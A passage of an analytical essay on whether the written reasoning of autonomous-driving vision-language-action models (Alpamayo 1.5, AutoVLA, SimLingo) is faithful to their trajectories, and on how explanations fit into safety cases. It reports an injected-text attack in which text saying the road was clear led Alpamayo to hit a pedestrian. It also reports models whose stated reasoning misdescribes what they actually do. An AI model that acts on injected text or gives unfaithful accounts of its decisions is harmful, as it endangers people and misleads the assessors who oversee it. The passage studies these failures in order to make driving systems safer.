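Manalu and colleagues call the overall link weak because even the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and the edit with the largest effect moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's planned trajectory by about 2.1 metres. The two studies agree fairly well that meaning influences Alpamayo 1.5 and hardly influences ORION. Nguyen and colleagues' effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, since Alpamayo had never trained on images from their simulator.

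Text that influences the driving can still describe it inaccurately. When Alpamayo 1.5's text indicated a move to the left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text and trajectory matched in 187 of 202 scenes. This comparison may understate Alpamayo's accuracy, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the trajectory ended relative to its start. On a road that bends left, a car can move slightly right within its lane and still end up to the left of where it started.

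Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by judging by hand whether Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories matched its text in 150 simulated cases. They first checked the text alone and found 50 of the 150 rationales unreliable, mostly because they described something the cameras did not show. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. That left 74 cases with both a reliable rationale and a matching trajectory. The sample deliberately covers many kinds of manoeuvre, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

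Of the 26 trajectories that did not match their text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A runtime check for mismatches could therefore help even if the text is unfaithful, because a mismatch suggests that something has gone wrong. But most mismatches were harmless, and the check cannot catch an unsafe trajectory that matches its text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects in a scene affect the car, which could soon affect it, and which are irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to produce more accurate trajectories. This is consistent with the finding that text influences Alpamayo 1.5, because a comparison between models cannot show what happens inside any one of them.

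Training can somewhat improve the match between a model's stated reasoning and its trajectory. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared two Alpamayo versions on 200 samples and found that reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward for reasoning that fits the scene, the stated decision and the trajectory. Its response to unusual changes in a scene was 1.6 times as strong as a leading model's. But they point out that a model can pass all these consistency checks and still compute its trajectory without using the text. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that counterfactual reasoning mainly changed which actions models chose, and did less to tie their reasoning to what the cameras showed.

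Faithful reasoning also brings a danger, because if the text controls the driving, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5, which otherwise always stopped, hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Developers therefore have to check the text as they would any other safety-relevant signal. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) makes that check easier by keeping the reasoning model outside the planner and limiting its output to facts about the scene that someone can check. It then measures whether those facts change the planner's candidate paths.

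### The case for models that people can read

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users do not know where. For a planner that makes ten decisions a second, an explanation that is right 95% of the time is wrong 1,800 times an hour. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful quantities.

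A planner that receives a list of objects and speeds has inputs of that kind, and PDM-Closed's scores on nuPlan support Rudin's point about accuracy. The best reply is that the car still needs a trained network to turn camera pixels into objects. Researchers, including Rudin, have built readable image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but detecting everything on a street is much harder. A readable planner can also be unsafe, as PDM-Closed's 25 at-fault collisions show.

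Others hold that safety should rest on verified behaviour. A pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car stops, and a plausible explanation may persuade an assessor to stop looking for faults. European regulators largely took this approach in EU Regulation 2022/1426. Its weakness, which Eriksson (2026) identifies in *A Laboratory on the Road*, is that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, so testing continues on public roads with the public as its subjects. Someone also has to choose the test scenes, and a car that passes them for the wrong reason may fail when that reason is absent.

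A third position is that explanations are supporting evidence, useful for finding faults and checking assumptions. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) argues that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as public trust. Bagnell's green-light example shows how. The main objection is that developers choose which explanations to present and may stop searching once they find a reassuring one.

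This third position seems the most convincing, as long as developers use explanations to look for faults and not to rule them out. Developers waste an afternoon of testing if an importance map wrongly points to the hazard lights, but a dangerous car may go on the road if an assessor accepts a wrong explanation as proof that the lights don't matter.

### One claim with and without an explanation

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo in simulation. They divided the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe into narrower claims about situations such as junctions and overtaking, until evidence could support each one. They list commentary that suits the scene as one of its functions. Evidence of suitable commentary would support a claim about that function, but would not show that the stated reasons determine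 how the car drives.

Part of a safety case for the car approaching the van might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- **Claim:** the car slows to 20 km/h or less before passing a stopped van with a pedestrian beside it.
- **Evidence:** it did so in 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure.
- **Assumption:** the simulated encounters vary everything that affects whether the car slows.

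If a planner completes 3,000 test encounters with pedestrians without a failure, then by the 3/N rule its failure rate in similar encounters is at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Applying this bound to real traffic assumes that the tests represent the encounters the planner will face there. Without an explanation of the planner's decisions, an assessor might check that the tests vary the pedestrian's position, clothing and lighting, and then accept that assumption.

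Now suppose the developers produce importance maps and find that they highlight the van's hazard lights. The developers switch the lights off in 200 of the scenes, leaving the pedestrian in place, and the car fails to slow in 40. The lights were on in all 3,000 simulator tests, so those tests could not have revealed this. If 30% of stopped vans on real streets have their lights off, the car would fail in 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of encounters. That is 60 times the limit calculated from the tests.

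The developers retrain the network and run 3,000 new encounters without a failure, half of them with the lights off. The calculated limit is again 1 in 1,000, but it now covers a wider range of encounters. The explanation has strengthened the assumption about test coverage, and the new tests support the claim about slowing down. Because the developers tested what the importance map suggested, the map did not have to be faithful.

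Written reasoning could have made the safety case look stronger even though its claim was false. If the original network had written "Slow down for the pedestrian" in all 3,000 encounters, an assessor might have taken this as evidence that the lights did not matter.

Restricting the planner's inputs would help more directly. If the planner receives only the positions, sizes, types and speeds of objects, an engineer can see that hazard lights are not among its inputs. This works for both learned and hand-engineered planners, although the lights could still affect how perception detects the van. Someone who can read the whole planner may find other problems, such as PDM-Closed's forecast that a standing pedestrian will not move.

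When developers search for a wrong cue and find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planner relies on a wrong cue, and the method finds 60% of such cues without false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If the method finds only 10% of wrong cues, the chance falls only to about 9%. Developers can estimate this detection rate by deliberately training several networks to rely on known wrong cues, such as hazard lights, and counting how many of those cues the method finds.
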